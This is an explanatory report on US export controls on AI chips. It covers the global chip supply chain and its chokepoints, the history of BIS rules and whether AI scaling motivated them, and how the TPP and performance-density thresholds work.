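# Export controls, state pressure on the AI chip supply chain, and quiet government purchases of computing power

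## What does a government control when it controls AI chips?

Export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain processors, or the machines and parts used to make them, to certain countries or customers. The United States introduced the broadest of these controls against China in October 2022 and has revised them several times since. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The policy depends on two facts: today's largest AI systems need tens of thousands of specialised chips, and a small number of companies, most of them in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, perform the hardest steps of making those chips.

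### Compute and scaling

Compute is the computing power that goes into an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. Training is the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development, but adds that inference for all of a model's users together generally uses many times more compute. A shortage of chips therefore limits both how large a model a country's companies can train and how many people can then use it.

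Scaling means making models more capable by training and running them with more compute and data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3.14 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or some 1,600 times as much. Nvidia's H100, the chip to which other AI chips are usually compared, performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that rate, a single H100 would take ten years to train GPT-3 and about 16,000 years to train Grok 4. A hundred thousand H100s would still take two months to train Grok 4, and longer in practice because chips run below their peak speed during training.

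Neural networks mostly multiply grids of numbers. Ordinary processors are badly suited to this work, whereas an AI chip (usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU) does many of the multiplications at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, trace how Nvidia adapted its products to the task. From 2017 it added small units that each do 64 multiply-and-add steps in one tick of the chip's clock, enough to multiply two four-by-four grids. The researchers find that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic has doubled about every 1.4 years.

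Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or a method at almost no cost, and it is hard to take back. A chip is a physical object that somebody has to make, ship, house and power, and a seller can refuse to supply it. Sastry and colleagues call this excludability, and they argue that compute has more of it than any other input to AI. They also concede that specialised systems, including some with military uses, can do impressive things with far less compute than the largest models need. Chip controls therefore have little effect on those systems.

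By May 2026 the world's AI compute equalled around 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That total doubles every seven months, give or take about a month, according to Epoch data summarized in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). If that pace holds, a country that kept all its chips but bought no more for seven months would see its share of the world total fall by half.

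### One chip, from design to data centre

Nvidia designs the circuits of its Rubin processors but owns no factory that could make them. According to Epoch, Nvidia's chips supply more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and chips from Google and Amazon supply most of the rest. (Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share at over 90 per cent in 2024, but they counted only data-centre GPUs, which exclude the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves.) All three companies are American, so the US government could withhold the world's leading designs on its own. China's main alternative is Huawei, which designs its own AI processors.

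To turn the design into a chip, a factory uses light to print patterns onto a polished silicon disc called a wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) names the Dutch company ASML as their only provider, so the Netherlands could block their sale without help from other countries. This would take effect slowly, because it would stop new production lines but leave existing ones running. Sastry and colleagues also mention arguments that a chipmaker could produce high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently. China has leverage of its own further up the supply chain, in minerals.

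Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates chip fabrication. It is the largest of the foundries, which are companies that make chips to other companies' designs. Sources give three quite different figures for its market share.

- CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, credits it with roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips.
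- Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts it at 73 per cent of revenue among pure foundries in the second quarter of 2026, old and new processes together.
- The market analysts at IDC (2026) expect 44 per cent for the year, on a much wider definition of the industry.

For AI, the 90 per cent is the relevant figure, though CNAS takes it from a 2024 article and it may be going out of date. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung brought chips of the newest class, "2 nanometre", to market before TSMC did. (The nanometre labels no longer measure anything on the chip, but a smaller number means a more advanced process.) But neither rival could replace TSMC soon. If Taiwan refused to supply chips, the world would lose most of its supply of AI chips, and TSMC's first factory in Arizona, which makes 4-nanometre chips, would cover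 only a fraction of the loss.

A finished logic chip is of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory bandwidth has doubled about every 3.3 years, less than half the pace of arithmetic, so a fast processor increasingly sits idle until data arrives. Three companies share the HBM market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, down from 64 per cent a year earlier, Samsung 33 per cent and the American firm Micron 18 per cent. South Korea, home of the first two, could therefore withhold about five-sixths of the supply. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has climbed from 4 to 10 per cent of the market for DRAM, the general class of working memory to which HBM belongs, but Counterpoint does not list it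 among the HBM suppliers.

Joining the processor to its memory is called advanced packaging. TSMC dominates this step too, and nearly every major AI chip uses its CoWoS process, which gives Taiwan a second point at which it can withhold chips. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then do much of the work of mounting the packaged chips in servers, alongside American server companies such as Dell and Supermicro. Server assembly relies less on rare equipment than the earlier steps do, and a determined buyer could more easily arrange it elsewhere, so it gives governments a better opportunity to track chips than to withhold them.

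Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All five companies are American, but they also build data centres abroad and rent out much of their compute. A law about shipments does not by itself stop a customer from using a chip over a network, because the customer doesn't have to import it.

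No country controls the whole AI chip supply chain, but several control a part that the others cannot quickly replace. Allen and Goldston cite an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip could cross international borders 70 times or more before the product reaches its buyer. The United States stands out for its position in chip design and chipmaking machinery, and for laws that turn that position into authority over factories in other countries.

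### Which steps are short in 2026

A refusal to supply does the most harm when the buyer has no other supplier. In 2024 and 2025, the most common limit on new AI data centres was electricity. By 2026, CNAS reports, it was the supply of chips, and especially of two components.

One is the logic wafer. TSMC ran its 3-nanometre lines, which make Rubin and Google's latest chip, at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 and has run them near or above 100 per cent since the end of that year, partly by putting off maintenance. Customers have booked the 2-nanometre lines through 2028 and all the capacity of a fourth Arizona factory that TSMC has not begun to build. A new factory takes two to four years. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027, and in September *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), from the market research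 firm TrendForce, still described supply of the advanced processes as constrained.

The other is memory. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so each increase in HBM output causes a large cut in the memory supply for phones and laptops. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600 per cent in 2025. The head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

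Packaging held up chip production in 2023 but is now less of a constraint. CNAS quotes SemiAnalysis as calling it "tight but easing", though a packaging shortage reportedly led forecasters to cut their estimate of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million.

Part of the explanation is that TSMC and the big memory makers were cautious. They invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had appeared, because they remembered earlier booms that ended in empty factories. Of the more than twenty significant memory producers in the 1990s, three main ones survive. Output in 2026 is roughly what a few companies' boards decided to pay for several years ago, and no price offered today changes it much.

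Scarcity also means that a seller loses little by refusing one buyer, because it can supply others instead. In March 2026, while regulatory uncertainty held up sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip to China, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin, for which American companies had firm orders. CNAS concludes that every chip exported to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. That seems roughly right for 2026, but the trade-off is not exactly one for one. The H200 is made on an older logic process than Rubin, so the two compete more directly for memory and packaging than for the scarcest wafers. CNAS is also arguing for tighter controls, and its claim would no longer hold once the new factories open.

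### How an export control works

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Commerce Control List, which gives each class of controlled goods, software or technology a classification number. AI chips above certain performance thresholds fall under number 3A090. Whether a seller needs an export licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use.

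An exporter that needs a licence may still be able to get one. BIS also publishes a review policy, which tells applicants how it will treat them. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant can show an unusual reason to approve, while under case-by-case review it weighs each application on its merits. This difference can matter more than which chips are on the list. On 15 January 2026, BIS moved certain advanced chips for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters still needed a licence, but a trade that had been almost entirely closed became possible.

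The Entity List restricts exports by buyer instead of by product. Exporters need a licence to supply the foreign organisations it names, even with goods that would not otherwise require one. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026) describes an April 2026 settlement with Coastal PVA Technology, an American company that had sold EAR99 items to Chinese organisations on the list. EAR99 is the residual category for goods that appear nowhere on the Commerce Control List. Other provisions cover particular uses, such as the production of advanced chips, and the services of American citizens and companies who help with that production. When BIS needs to act quickly, it can skip rule-making and send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company at once.

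All of this assumes that American law applies to the goods. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty*, another law firm's account of a case involving the Chinese foundry SMIC, sets out the traditional tests. An item was subject to the rules if it was shipped from the United States, if it was of American origin, or if it came from abroad but contained more than a set share of controlled American content, 25 per cent in that case. A chip from a Taiwanese factory would often meet none of these conditions and so fall outside the rules.

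The foreign direct product rule closes that gap. It extends American jurisdiction to foreign goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or of equipment that is itself such a product. Chip factories everywhere depend on American machines, and Allen and Goldston conclude that the December 2024 version of the rule treats effectively every chip on earth as American in origin. A company can therefore no longer escape the controls merely by being outside the United States, though a chip needs a licence only if the item, buyer or use meets the terms of a particular control.

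### A Chinese order at a Taiwanese factory

Suppose a Chinese company designs a processor and pays TSMC to make it. The factory is in Taiwan and no American firm is party to the sale, but TSMC's production lines include American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule can bring the chip under American law. If the chip meets the definition of a controlled AI chip, TSMC needs a licence from the US government to deliver it.

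TSMC sees a chip's design and the customer's name, and either may mislead. In 2024 TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC chip inside, although Huawei had been on the Entity List for years. The chip matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. That November, according to Reuters' *U.S. Ordered TSMC to Halt Shipments to China of Chips* (2024), the Commerce Department sent TSMC an "is informed" letter, and TSMC told affected Chinese customers that it was suspending shipments of AI chips at 7 nanometres and below. In January 2025 BIS issued general rules on the checks that foundries and packaging companies must make.

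Under those rules, TSMC could make certain Chinese designs without individual licences if it examined them and established that they fell below the controlled level. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 ended that option. Its central provision, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), is that a foundry "must presume" that any logic chip at 16/14 nanometres or below which meets certain transistor-count criteria is a controlled AI chip, unless an approved designer vouches for it. Designers with headquarters or a parent company in China can no longer rebut that presumption unless BIS has authorised or approved them. The approved list includes Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but no mainland Chinese firm.

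TSMC responded within days. Two people familiar with its instructions told Reuters that it was halting affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained an American licence (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times). Chinese designers may generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips, provided these use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Most leading AI chips need 7 nanometres or better. The presumption also covers many chips unrelated to data centres, since phones, televisions and cars use 16-nanometre chips too. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had held back shipments to some non-Chinese customers while it checked them, though TSMC has not confirmed this.

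TSMC, a Taiwanese company, obeys an American agency because it could face a large fine and because it needs American machines and customers. Reuters' *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* reported in 2025 that, according to two people familiar with the Sophgo investigation, the penalty could be $1 billion or more. Taiwan's government has so far asked less of the company. As of October 2026, it did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime. Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*, which relays a Bloomberg interview, reports that the economics minister plans to change this by adding advanced chips and AI servers to Taiwan's own control list, but he gave no date.

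## Did governments act because they saw AI scaling?

The United States cut China off from the most advanced AI chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The close timing makes it easy to believe the scaling explanation, which is that government officials noticed that models improved as they grew, realized that this growth required chips, and moved to control the chips.

According to the security explanation, officials first restricted chips and chipmaking machines because of nuclear weapons, supercomputers and a dispute over the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. AI became a reason later, when a few policy analysts pointed out that the same hardware trained neural networks.

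If governments acted because they saw AI scaling, export controls should have followed impressive models, and the officials who wrote the controls should have talked about training and compute. If governments acted because of military rivalry, the controls should have come before those models, and officials should have given other reasons. The most important models for this comparison are GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, and ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022.

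### Supercomputers and nuclear weapons

In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it would need a licence to ship its Xeon and Xeon Phi processors to certain Chinese supercomputing projects, according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*. Intel applied, and eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* reports that regulators turned it down. The processors were for Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. Tianhe-2 had been the fastest computer in the world since June 2013.

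In February 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security added China's National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centres to the Entity List, without mentioning AI in its reasons. *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) states that the university had used American processors and boards to build the Tianhe supercomputers, which were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities".

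Tianhe-2 was large enough to matter for AI. At the speed eWeek gives, 33.68 quadrillion operations a second, it would have needed about three and a half months to perform as many operations as GPT-3's training took. It would have trained GPT-3 badly, because its designers built it for high-precision simulation, not neural networks. Still, five years before GPT-3 existed, the United States was denying chips to a computer roughly large enough to train it, and its reasons were unrelated to GPT-3.

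The later supercomputer listings followed the same pattern. In June 2019 BIS listed the Chinese company Sugon, three related firms and a computing institute in Wuxi. The law firm Winston & Strawn quotes BIS as saying that Sugon, the institute and the defence university led China's effort to build exascale computers, which perform 10¹⁸ calculations a second. BIS also cited their ties to the military. It listed seven more organisations in April 2021, almost a year after GPT-3. The full title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), gives the reason as their support for "China's Military Modernization".

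### Huawei and the Dutch machine

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV lithography machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020, reports that American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited the machine but found too little American content to bring it under US law.

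That left American officials to persuade the Dutch, and they held at least four rounds of talks. In June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. When Rutte visited the White House that July, officials gave him an intelligence report on what might follow if China got the technology. ASML's licence had expired on 30 June, and the Dutch government decided not to renew it. When Reuters published its account, the $150 million machine had still not shipped.

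Reuters describes the machine as needed to make the world's fastest microprocessors, with consumer and military uses, and does not mention AI. The intelligence report is not public, and it may have discussed AI.

Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* connects the campaign to 5G, the mobile network technology in which Huawei was a leading supplier. On this view, the US government realised it depended on Asian and European companies for both 5G equipment and chips, and wanted time to catch up. This judgement was made afterwards, but it fits the dates, since the US tried to slow Huawei down in the same year that it began lobbying the Dutch.

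The Huawei dispute was about telephone networks, but it also produced one of the main legal tools of the later chip controls. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but the company could still buy chips from factories outside the United States. In 2020 BIS closed that gap with a stricter foreign direct product rule for Huawei alone, as explained by Saif Khan, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) (Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*). BIS wrote similar rules for supercomputers and advanced computing in October 2022, and the method now reaches AI chips in Taiwan.

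A 2018 case had even less to do with AI. BIS listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, for allegedly stealing trade secrets from the American firm Micron. Engineers from the American equipment companies left Jinhua's new $6 billion plant, ASML's staff soon followed, and Jinhua halted operations in 2019. American officials had seen that they could stop a chip factory by cutting off its suppliers.

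Khan's figures also show that controls were getting looser for much of this time. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019. In 2016 the United States took an important class of etching machines off its control list. In 2018 exporters filed only seven licence applications to send chipmaking equipment to China, and the government approved them all. During these years AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the best human players of the board game Go. If progress in AI had been drawing officials' attention to chips, they probably would not have relaxed controls on the machines that make them.

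### The analysts who tied chips to AI

Khan had made the connection to AI in December 2019 in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies*, where he defined AI as "modern compute-intensive AI techniques, particularly deep learning". He gave AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, as an example, and wrote that training a leading system of that kind could cost tens of millions of dollars on AI chips and orders of magnitude more on older or less specialised ones.

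Khan then looked for the part of the supply chain that China would find hardest to replace. He chose photolithography machines, because only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the kinds needed for advanced chips. If the Netherlands and Japan refused to supply them, and the United States and Japan also withheld other equipment, Chinese factories would eventually be able to make 90-nanometre chips at best. Leading AI chips were typically at 16 nanometres or below. He expected China to depend on foreign equipment for at least another decade.

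So at least one analyst, Khan, based his argument on computing power before GPT-3 appeared. He argued that without good chips, AI is too expensive to train and too slow to use. But he did not make the claim that the scaling explanation depends on, that models would keep becoming more capable if companies made them larger.

His CSET colleague Carrick Flynn held a view of AI even further from scaling. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) wrote that the US government had "recently begun to pay close attention" to exports of AI and related technology. A 2018 law required BIS to review its controls on emerging technologies, and the candidates included AI chips and quantum computing. Yet Flynn described trained AI systems as narrow, single-purpose tools that mostly depend on huge human-labelled datasets. He alluded to OpenAI's 2019 decision to initially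 withhold a model, but as an example of a dispute over openness, and he drew no conclusion about where larger models might lead.

Flynn also advised against the policy the United States later adopted. He wanted strict controls on chipmaking equipment, but thought AI chips were "not yet a promising target". He argued that if the United States refused to sell chips while still selling the machines to make them, China would build its own chip industry, and American companies would lose income and leverage. For the time being, he preferred to block chip sales only for particular dangerous users and uses.

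Flynn's evidence was the refusal to let Intel supply Chinese supercomputers, but his account does not match the official notice. He says export controls stopped Intel from supplying China's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer in 2016, and that China used its own SW26010 chips instead and made TaihuLight the fastest computer in the world. Khan's survey of October 2020 also links the 2015 listing to TaihuLight. But the 2015 notice concerned the Tianhe machines, and BIS did not list the supercomputing centre in Wuxi, which houses TaihuLight, until 2021. China did build the world's fastest computer from domestic chips soon after the refusal. However, the causal link is less clear than either analyst suggests, so the example supports Flynn's warning less than it seems to.

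In April 2020 the two analysts made a fuller case for equipment controls in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They listed AI as one of several uses of advanced chips, along with 5G, autonomous drones, surveillance, and the supercomputers that states use for cryptography and for designing hypersonic and nuclear weapons. They estimated that equipment controls would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent if advanced chips were given more weight. They also wanted democracies to keep selling chips to China for peaceful commercial purposes, so that China would stay dependent on imports and its suppliers could refuse to sell to the army and the surveillance agencies.

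GPT-3 appeared the month after that paper. When Khan surveyed American controls in October 2020, he found that the general control list still did not cover GPUs. It had an entry for "neural network integrated circuits" dating back to at least 2003, but he thought it unclear whether custom AI chips were covered. A government that had just concluded that the future of AI depended on training compute would probably have controlled GPUs first.

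Even so, official interest in AI was growing. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. It advised the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, and to coordinate with the Netherlands and Japan on denying China advanced lithography machines. The second proposal was close to Khan's. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), published the same month by the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, judged further use of export controls likely. But it noted that the Commerce Department had so far controlled very few emerging technologies, and said it "remains to be seen" whether the department would add controls on AI and semiconductors.

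The people writing about these questions formed a small circle. Khan was a co-author of the Oxford report. Flynn thanked Khan, Jade Leung and Jason Matheny in his brief, and Fischer and colleagues thanked Flynn and Matheny in theirs. Matheny was CSET's founding director and a member of the national commission. The analysts' ideas could therefore easily have reached the government, but that doesn't establish that the government acted on them.

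### Jones and the overhang

GPT-3 was the large model most likely to alarm people in 2020, and it did alarm Andy Jones. That July he published *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. He used "overhang" to mean a period in which people could already build transformative AI but have not realised it. When somebody does, the result is far more capable than others expected. Jones thought GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

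Jones's argument was mostly arithmetic. He started with an estimate that the compute to train GPT-3 cost $5 million, and added perhaps $10 million for staff. The compute estimate was based on Nvidia V100 chips priced at $10,000 each, performing 30 trillion operations a second, with the price spread over a year. On those assumptions, a quadrillion operations a second for one day costs about $1,000. The faster neural-network circuits in a $1,000 gaming card could in principle cut this to $25, though he suspected that other bottlenecks would keep the cost higher.

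Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment. A project a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would cost $1 billion or more, about 1 per cent of that. Jones concluded that the companies could easily afford it and only had to believe it was worth doing.

Jones considered what might stop companies from training larger models, including a shortage of text, the difficulty of connecting hundreds of thousands of chips, and the supply of the chips themselves. GPT-3 had needed the equivalent of about 500 V100s for a year, which he put at 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in a quarter. A model a hundred times larger would therefore take an entire quarter's sales, and several companies trying at once could exhaust the supply. Nvidia could not fix that shortage within months. Jones had noticed the dependence on chips that export controls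 exploit, but he treated it only as a limit on how fast companies could grow.

He discussed governments as a source of money. He thought private investment could plausibly support models up to a thousand times larger than GPT-3. A further thousandfold increase would bring the cost to about $1 trillion, more than markets could currently raise, but "nation-states could pick up the torch". His precedent was the Apollo programme, which took a share of American output that would be worth about $1 trillion today.

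Nine months later, when a reader asked whether he had changed his mind, Jones called his own post "pretty 'shrill'" and wrote that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". He still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a system ten times larger than GPT-3 within 18 months, but he now thought a hundredfold increase in that time was very unlikely. He still believed companies could afford much larger projects. He thought he had been wrong to assume that others would react to GPT-3 as strongly as he had. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it, even among people he would have expected to do so.

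In the comments under the post, the writer Gwern had objected that Google's AI researchers had the money to scale up but did not believe scale was what mattered. If many specialists were unconvinced by GPT-3, there is little reason to think it convinced export officials.

Jones was more accurate about size than about timing. If training compute had grown steadily from GPT-3 to Grok 4, it would have passed his hundredfold figure after about three years, roughly twice the 18 months he had come to treat as the limit of "months".

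### The rule of October 2022

BIS announced new controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. The law firm Covington describes them as part of a broader policy of technology containment that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had previewed in a speech three weeks earlier (*US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing*, 2022).

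AI was prominent among the reasons the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave for its controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS cited China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, guide autonomous systems, jam signals and watch its own citizens. It gave as much attention to nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, whose designers need supercomputers for their calculations. It did not mention language models or the idea that models improve as they grow. When BIS named the Chinese organisations that most concerned it, it referred to the supercomputer listings of 2015, 2019 and 2021.

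This looks like the next step in a policy that was already seven years old, but some of the evidence suggests otherwise. In its press release for the rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) referred to restrictions it had placed on particular companies in the preceding months, covering advanced chips "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications". That wording is much closer to the language of AI scaling than anything in the earlier notices. The scope of the new rule suggests something similar. A government worried only about weapons simulation could have restricted only supercomputers and named laboratories, but BIS required a licence to send the best AI chips to anybody in China, including online retailers.

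GPT-3 had been public for more than two years when the rule was issued, so officials may well have had systems like it in mind. ChatGPT cannot have prompted the rule, because it had not yet been released. The dates fit the security explanation better than the scaling explanation for why the United States first controlled chips. Progress in AI may still have helped persuade officials to extend the controls from military laboratories to a whole country.

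The order of events cannot show what officials privately wanted. BIS must justify its controls on national security or foreign policy grounds, so an official who mainly feared losing a commercial race in AI would still have cited military uses such as missiles. Much of the intelligence behind the controls is also secret.

The dates also cannot establish how much the CSET analysts influenced the government. Their papers came first, but the government did not follow their advice closely. Flynn wanted equipment controls in place before any broad control on chips, and BIS introduced both at once. Khan and Flynn wanted chip sales to Chinese civilians to continue, but BIS adopted a presumption of denial for most such sales. Officials may have drawn harsher conclusions from the analysts' account of the supply chain, or they may have reached those conclusions without it.

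### After ChatGPT

AI models released after the controls began could not have prompted them, but they could change how officials thought about the policy. The clearest sign of such a change is a January 2025 BIS rule on the worldwide spread of AI technology, which for the first time required licences to export the weights of certain AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). The requirement applied to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times as many as GPT-3. That threshold makes sense only if training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do, so by then the idea of scaling had entered American export law. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

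BIS issued that rule a week before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American systems and, according to DeepSeek, cost little to train. DeepSeek's success drew attention to Chinese AI, but officials could conclude either that the controls were pointless, because a Chinese company had managed with fewer chips, or that they should be tighter, because such a company would be more formidable with unlimited chips.

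The largest data centres made scaling visible to people who had never read a paper about it. A site that draws a gigawatt uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, and its owners have to negotiate with utilities and local governments. Yet export controls did not tighten steadily in response. BIS relaxed its licensing policy on certain advanced chips for China in January 2026, while companies were building at that scale.

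Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a more capable model than its predecessors, in the spring of 2026. Any effect of Mythos is difficult to separate from demands that predate it. That April John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China Committee, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to restrict ASML's sales to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). The article mentions AI as one use for chips made with ASML's machines, after phones and electric cars. Moolenaar praised the first Trump administration's approach to lithography exports. His request was much like the one American officials made to the Dutch in 2018, but it covered ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines.

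## How do the American controls on AI chips work?

In October 2022 BIS defined "advanced AI chip" using two numbers that exporters could check. A chip needed a licence for China if its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, was 4,800 or more and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The exchange rate, known as interconnect bandwidth, matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and each chip has to wait for results from others. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip when GPT-3 appeared, scored 4,992 on the first measure and exchanged exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence.

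Nvidia then made the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, an H100 with its connections slowed in the same way. Nvidia could export both to China without a licence. Much of the history since then has followed the same pattern. BIS restricts something it can measure, sellers or buyers find an arrangement the restriction doesn't cover, and BIS adds another restriction.

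The 2022 rule also covered many less powerful chips if the exporter knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a machine that performs at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less.

### Total processing performance

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect test, so slowing a chip's connections no longer helped. It now judged chips by their total processing performance (TPP) and by their performance density. The formula for TPP is:

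TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each step counts as two operations. Manufacturers usually advertise a speed that already counts both, so one multiplies that speed by the bit length without doubling it and, if the chip works at several bit lengths, takes the highest result. The calculation excludes the higher speeds advertised for "sparse" data, where the chip skips over zeros.

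The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It runs twice as fast at 8 bits, so its TPP is the same. The H200 has the same processor with larger and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 36,000. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same totals for these three chips. The H20, which Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rule, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368.

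A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. With that threshold alone, a company could have sold many small chips, each just below it, for the buyer to connect together. To prevent this, the rules also use performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. BIS also created a middle category of chips that exporters could often ship without a full licence after notifying BIS. It covers data-centre chips with a density below 5.92 that have either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

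The H20 falls outside even the middle category. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia almost certainly designed the chip to stay under these limits.

The 2023 rule also covered more places and buyers. BIS had originally aimed the chip controls at China, but it extended them to about 40 countries. It also extended them to companies anywhere in the world with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and American regulations call them Country Group D:5. (A "restricted company", from here on, is one tied to Macau or a D:5 country in this way.)

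### Memory and chipmaking machines

Limits on finished chips do not stop China from making its own. Since October 2022, BIS has therefore also required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with 128 or more layers. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the list of controlled machines, which then included some of the older deep-ultraviolet lithography machines as well as extreme-ultraviolet ones.

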